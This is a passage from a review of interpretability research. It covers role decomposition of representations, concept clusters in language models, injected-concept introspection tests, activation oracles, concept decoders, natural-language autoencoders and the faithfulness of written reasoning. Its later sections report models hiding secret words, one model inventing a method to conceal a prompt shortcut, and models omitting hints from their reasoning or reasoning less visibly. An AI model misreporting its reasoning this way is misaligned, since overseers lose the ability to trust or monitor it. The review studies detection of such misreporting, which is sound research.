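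If the equation is right, we can edit one part of a representation by subtracting the term for one filler and role and adding another. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model answers −14. Replacing the term for 3 with the term for 8 should change the answer to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. We can also change the role of "polite" from describing the object to describing the subject, which should make the model treat "the economists stopped the polite tourists" as "the polite economists stopped the tourists". The success rate averaged 90.3% over 31 kinds of edit.

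This is the kind of evidence that Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition requires, because the equation predicts the new answer before anyone runs the edited model. The edits also showed that, in this model, the identity of a word is fairly local and the structure of the sentence is distributed. To replace one word or number with another, it was almost enough to edit the activity at that word's position, but to move a word to a new role, the researchers had to edit the activity at many positions.

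An equation could also succeed by learning a separate code for each pair of filler and role, such as "cats as subject". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out of the equation's training and then tested it on them. If fillers and roles didn't combine systematically, the equation could do no better than guess which leftover filler goes in which empty role. With three missing pairs, that guess would be right one time in six. The equation did clearly better than this in almost all cases, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

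DISCOVER has limits as a way to read a network. Someone has to propose the roles first, and the method can't show that a successful set of roles is the only one that works. If the network tracks only positions from the left, an equation that also includes positions from the right will fit just as well. The fillers are the words, letters and numbers of the input, so the equation describes how the network represents its input but not what the network computes from it. It also doesn't explain how earlier layers produce that code. Analysing the six tasks took more than 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, even though their inputs were built from fixed templates.

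### Attractors in language models

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) claim to have found attractors in ordinary language models. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts about four fictional worlds, including Narnia and Star Wars. The prompts for each world had few words in common, but by layer 24 the model's activity had formed a separate cluster for each world. Other kinds of concept clustered at other layers, such as programming languages at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27.

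Chytas and Singh average the model's activity at a chosen layer across prompts about a concept. To see what the average stands for, they pass it through the model's final step, which scores possible output words. The average for Harry Potter favoured "wizard" and "Hogwarts", but also "London" and the pound sign. The one for Narnia favoured "Aslan" and "Oxford", but also "Tolkien", who wrote about a different world.

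Their clearest application is blocking a topic. In a test with questions about invented authors, they compared the model's activity with the stored average for each author to be removed, and replaced the answer with a fixed refusal if the two were similar enough. On the hardest version, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 97.7 to 19.5 out of 100, while its general ability score fell only from 62.7 to 61.3. The best trained method lowered the overlap to 6.9, but it also needed examples of what the model should keep. Chytas and Singh used similar averages to translate between programming languages, reduce false statements and generate training data.

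One concept can have several attractors. English formed two clusters when the prompts came from two collections with different styles. Python programs split into object-oriented and procedural clusters. Arithmetic examples clustered first by the number of digits, then by whether they added or subtracted, and then by the number added or subtracted. This matters for reading the model because a concept's average can fall between its clusters. If half of the English prompts lie near −1 on some axis and half near 1, their average is about 0, where there may be no English prompts. A label such as "English" then depends on which texts the researcher collected.

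These are also unlikely to be attractors in the Hopfield network sense, because a prompt passes through each layer of Llama only once, and each layer has different weights. Chytas and Singh support the comparison by fitting a simple repeated operation that moves the activity from the first layer to the clusters. But they require this operation to pull points together, so it has an attractor whether or not the model does. A better test would be to alter the activity at an early layer and see whether later layers undo the change. Until someone does that, "the average of a labelled cluster" is a safer description. Such an average can be used to detect a topic, as a probe can, but it doesn't show that the model has a unit for Narnia.

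### Symbolic and distributed

These results weaken the contrast between symbolic and distributed networks, which was the starting point of the argument for transparent units. McCoy and colleagues argue that networks come close to symbol systems without implementing them exactly. Their position falls between the traditional views that neural networks make symbols unnecessary and that a network can behave like a symbol system only by being one.

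Their best evidence comes from a network they trained to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activity at the final full stop. Given the activity of GPT-OSS's middle layer, the network got every word right in 71% of complex sentences. Given the equation's version of the same activity, it did so in 96%, although they had trained it only on the original. Apparently the network had learned to rely on a symbolic structure that is blurred in the original activity.

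Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about symbols inside networks. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, they argue that symbols describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve, and that a network's own processes may only approximate symbolic ones. Language models can combine known parts in new ways. About 67% of GPT-2's sentences had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. But these models learned from language and computer code, which are products of symbolic systems, so their success doesn't show that symbols play no part.

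A readable code doesn't guarantee that the network will handle new cases correctly. McCoy and colleagues cite networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject, which often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may build well-structured codes only for combinations that appeared in its training. Someone who found the codes for subjects and objects perfectly regular could therefore still be wrong about how the network will handle a familiar word in a new role.

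## Can a network report what its units represent?

In the methods described so far, an observer works out what a unit represents by looking up its name or by analysing its activity with a second program. A network might also report its own states, so people could ask it a question instead of measuring its units. To rely on its answer, we need to know whether the answer depends on the state it describes.

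Suppose a screen shows the name of the most active attractor unit in Zemel and Mozer's word network. A second screen isn't connected to the attractor units and instead looks up the input in a table of past results. When the input is DEG, the network settles on BEG, and both screens show BEG. If we then strengthen LEG, as Zemel and Mozer did, the network settles on LEG instead. The first screen changes to LEG, but the second still shows BEG, because only the first reports the network's state.

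A change in the represented content should therefore cause the report to change. To test this, we change the network's internal state while keeping the input fixed, and check whether the new report names the new content. Random changes of the same size serve as a control, as in removal tests. This test applies the causal standard for faithful explanations to an explanation that the network itself produces.

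A report can pass this test and still be wrong about the world. If a fox at dusk activates the "dog" unit, the report "dog" is accurate about the network's state even though the animal is a fox.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state:

1. Accuracy: the description is correct.
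2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would lead to a different description.
3. Internality: this influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written. Otherwise, a model that had just written three sentences about the sea could work out from them that it was preoccupied with the sea.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in this state before describing it, and doesn't simply turn the state into words.

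The first screen meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, because nothing in the network represents that BEG has won. The first three are enough for someone who only wants to inspect the network. The fourth matters if we want to know whether a network is in some sense aware of its own state, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence that this condition is met.

### One network for concepts, another for words

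If someone has already named a network's units, it is easy to attach a screen that displays what they represent. A person or a robot, however, has to learn which words go with which internal states. Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, propose that two attractor networks could do this together. One settles into a pattern for a concept, and the other into a pattern for a symbol, such as a word. Each receives the other's current pattern as part of its input.

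When the system receives a picture of a peach, the concept network settles first, into a pattern close to the one for a typical peach but adjusted for details such as a bruise. The symbol network can't settle from the picture alone, but the concept network's pattern pushes it towards the word "peach". When the system receives the word instead, the symbol network settles first and helps the concept network settle. Silver and Mitchell suggest that this is why people can sometimes describe an object before they remember its name, or recognize it but call it by the wrong name.

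They describe the link as a kind of introspection because the system can use symbols to approximate its own nonsymbolic states. They also suggest that the symbol network could explain a decision by replaying the steps by which the concept network settled.

Both networks use distributed patterns, so this proposal ties reports to stable states without requiring one unit per concept. The word "peach" also leaves out details in the concept pattern, such as the bruise. Because each network influences the other, a report could alter what it describes. If the symbol network settled on "plum" by mistake, its feedback might shift the concept network towards its pattern for plums, which would make the report accurate after the fact. To test the report, we would cut the feedback, change the concept pattern and see whether the word changes to match.

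Silver and Mitchell draw much of their evidence from brain imaging. When people read a word, researchers can decode its length from brain activity after about 100 to 150 milliseconds, but no longer by 300 milliseconds. Starting at about 200 to 250 milliseconds, they can decode whether the word names something graspable, and they can still do so until at least 500 milliseconds. These results fit separate codes for a word and its meaning, but they don't show that either code is an attractor or that one reports the other.

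The rest of the evidence comes from small experiments on parts of the design, as Silver and Mitchell don't test the complete architecture. In one experiment, networks that did arithmetic with pictures of handwritten digits were more accurate when they also had to output each digit's value. A "thermometer" code, which represents 5 by switching on five units, worked better than a local code with one unit per digit. So learning symbols can improve a calculation, but this doesn't show that the symbols describe the calculation correctly.

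### From continuous states to discrete symbols

Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, makes a related claim about the brain. In this account, a continuous system handles perception and movement, and a discrete system handles symbols. People can report something only after the brain has translated it from the first system into the second:

T: N(x) → s

N(x) is a neighbourhood of similar continuous states, and s is the single symbol that they all become. Yang suggests that a symbol is a sparse attractor state, so the neighbourhood is much like the attractor's basin.

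If this is right, the brain's patterns for different members of a category should become more alike when a person can report what they saw. Suppose the patterns for two dogs are 0.6 apart in a sensory area, while those for a dog and a cat are 1.0 apart. In an area that handles symbols, the patterns for the two dogs might be 0.1 apart when the person reports seeing a dog, but 0.5 apart when the same picture goes unnoticed. The distance between the dog and cat patterns would stay about the same.

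Yang offers this as a prediction and reports no new experiment. The existing evidence includes single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to an actress's photograph, her written name and her spoken name. Such neurons are evidence that the brain represents a person abstractly across senses, but not that someone needs these neurons to report whom they saw.

Confirming the prediction wouldn't show whether the change in the patterns made the report possible. People who have to answer "dog" or "cat" might form two distinct patterns because they are preparing one of two answers. A stronger test would be to change the discrete state directly and check whether the report changes with it.

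Yang describes large language models as continuous systems trained on the output of human symbol use, with no discrete symbol system of their own. The models' reports can therefore help us test whether a network needs discrete internal states to report what it represents.

### Planting a concept in a language model

Lindsey tested this by adding a concept to a model's activity and asking whether it noticed anything. To obtain a direction for "oceans", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about oceans" and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activity and asked whether it detected one, adding the direction while the model read the question and answered.

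A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and noticed the injection before mentioning the word. The last requirement excludes trials in which the model inferred the concept from its own answer. With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The production models, the versions released to customers, gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

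A "yes" from such a model is therefore much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of the trials include an injection, and a model says "yes" on 20% of those and on none of the others. Every "yes" is correct, but 44% of the "no" answers come from trials with an injection. However, a model with no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, most "yes" answers would be wrong if only 1 trial in 100 had an injection.

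Lindsey also injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no", to test whether injection made it more likely to answer "yes" to anything, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Random directions had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it gave on those trials had no clear pattern, so it may be able to detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

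In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The concept was clearly affecting the model's words, even though the model did not report it.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the reply, the model more often said that it had meant the word, and it gave a reason. Injecting a random concept, or injecting "bread" after the reply, didn't have the same effect. This is good evidence that the model's answer was grounded in its internal state before the reply, although the reason it gave was invented.

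Training and instructions also affect what a model reports. None of the base models Lindsey tested, which were trained only to predict text, identified injected concepts more often than it gave false alarms. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of an open model, Qwen-32B. By default the model denied the injection, but when the researchers translated its intermediate layers into likely output words, they found signs that it had detected one. These signs weakened in the final layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

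The same document also increased the information in the model's reports about which of nine concepts was present, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give 3.17 bits, so the reports were still far from reliable. But both studies show that a network with distributed codes can sometimes report its own states, so such reports don't require one unit per concept. When a model denies having a state, the denial may reflect how developers trained it to talk about itself.

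### Training a second model to describe the first

Researchers can train a copy of a model to describe the original's activity instead of relying on the model's own answers. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such copies on about a million examples. Each copy, called an oracle, receives the activity and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and outputs an answer in words. It also learns to predict the text that came before or after the activity.

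Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to hide something. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of the other tools that read internal activity. This is a useful result, but the oracle was still wrong about four times in five. They warn that the oracles often answer even when they have little information, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty.

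*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that people can read. An encoder turns the activity at each token into a list of 16 active concepts, chosen from 32,768. A decoder then answers questions using only these lists. Because the encoder never receives the question, it can't tailor the list to a particular answer.

In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for a large prime number, such as the 9,973rd, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked the model afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever mathematical method. The decoders revealed the hint much more often than Llama did. They also named injected concepts more often, although they had never been trained on altered activity.

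The list of concepts makes an answer easier to check, but it leaves out information. For the prime numbers, the decoder did best when it received the full activity instead of the list. On one type of disguised harmful request, removing the list more than tripled how often the decoder recognized what the model was about to do.

The names on the list can be misleading too. In one example, the decoder had to infer that the model assumed its user was male. The relevant concepts had descriptions such as "the name 'Luis'", though the user's message contained no such name. This looks like leakage, because the decoder seems to have used these concepts as signs of a male user.

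Huang and colleagues also asked why Llama refuses dangerous requests. Llama's answers usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of 50 requests, a concept related to legal matters was among the most active. This is limited support for the decoder's answers, because the description of this concept also includes full stops, which appear in almost any text. The evidence is better for the decoder's explanation of why Llama treats 9.11 as larger than 9.9. The decoder often mentioned dates, and in earlier work, suppressing units related to dates had corrected the error.

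### Plausible descriptions

A decoder can give a good answer without learning anything about how the model works. A layer's activity often contains enough information to reconstruct the input text, so the decoder could recover the text and answer as any reader would. If the text is a complaint about a late train, "the model thinks the user is annoyed" is a safe guess whether or not the model represents annoyance. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) proposes a control in which one model reconstructs the text from the activity and an ordinary language model answers from the reconstruction. If those answers are as good as the decoder's, the test doesn't require any special knowledge of the original model.

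Karvonen and colleagues addressed this problem by training models on facts about 100 fictional people and then giving them only a person's name. The oracle had to identify a fact, such as the person's favourite food, from the model's activity. Its accuracy was about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time, so the oracle missed most of the facts they could produce.

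*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improves the training data and uses activity from several layers, but still finds oracles hard to evaluate because of text reconstruction. Further training can also make an oracle fail to mention a particular concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activity from whether an oracle can put it into words. If an oracle doesn't mention deception, for instance, the model may still represent it.

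*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs no questions. One model describes the activity in a short English text, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The method is like a sparse autoencoder with sentences in place of the list of features.

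Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a sentence can identify a state without describing it correctly. Suppose the activity has only two patterns, one for recipes and one for stories about dogs. The first model could write "a story about dogs" for every recipe and "a recipe" for every dog story. If the second model learned the same reversed code, it would reconstruct every pattern perfectly from false descriptions.

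Such a complete reversal is unlikely in real training, because the describing model first learns from summaries of the text and is then penalized for straying far from their style. But neither measure checks whether each claim is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training compares the reconstruction with one target at a time, so a description doesn't have to rule out other accounts of the same activity.

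Changing the description gives better evidence. In one case, the description of a model's activity as it wrote a rhyming couplet included a plan to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", reconstructed the activity from both descriptions and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This supports the claim about the planned word, but other claims in the same description would need their own tests.

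In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried rewarding claims that another model could verify from the text. A short period of this training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but they became vague with longer training. The reward also can't correct a claim about the model's intentions if the text contains no evidence either way.

Better reconstruction doesn't always mean a more useful description. With longer training, reconstruction improved, but the descriptions became less informative about the methods a model used for maths problems and about when a book was written. Still, Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging a writer's native language from these descriptions than from the writer's own text, so the descriptions do make available some information that the model has trouble reporting when asked.

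Their most relevant test concerns causes. Qwen answered 31 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked. The mark was on the right answer in the first 30 and on a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the error, then checked whether the description matched the result. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. This may be because the activity contains little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

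### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a sequence of discrete symbols that anyone can read, and the model uses it as input for the words that follow. It is the closest thing in ordinary language models to a network that computes with named states.

But the text carries only a small part of what the model computes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can convey at most 16.6 bits. A layer of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, holds 65,536 bits per token. A thousand tokens of reasoning convey at most about a quarter of what one layer can hold for a single token. Later steps can also use the internal activity at earlier tokens, so information can pass between steps without appearing in the text.

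The model may also use words for a purpose that differs from their ordinary meaning. If training rewards correct answers, the model can learn to write whatever phrases lead to them, regardless of what those phrases ordinarily mean. If training rewards reasoning that people like, the model can learn to write a convincing argument for an answer it reached in another way. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models used hints to reach their answers but didn't mention the hints in their written reasoning.

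We can test written reasoning as we tested the two screens. Suppose a model has to calculate 12 × 15 + 20 and writes "12 × 15 = 180, plus 20 is 200". We change 180 to 170, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If it answers 190, it used the written number. If it still answers 200, it may have calculated the answer internally, or noticed the mistake and corrected it. We would also need to look at its internal activity to tell which happened.

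We can also change a possible cause of the answer, such as a hint in the prompt, instead of changing the written reasoning. If removing the hint changes the answer, reasoning that never mentioned the hint was incomplete, even if every step was correct.

Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't solve a problem without it, because the text must then contain information the calculation needs. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.
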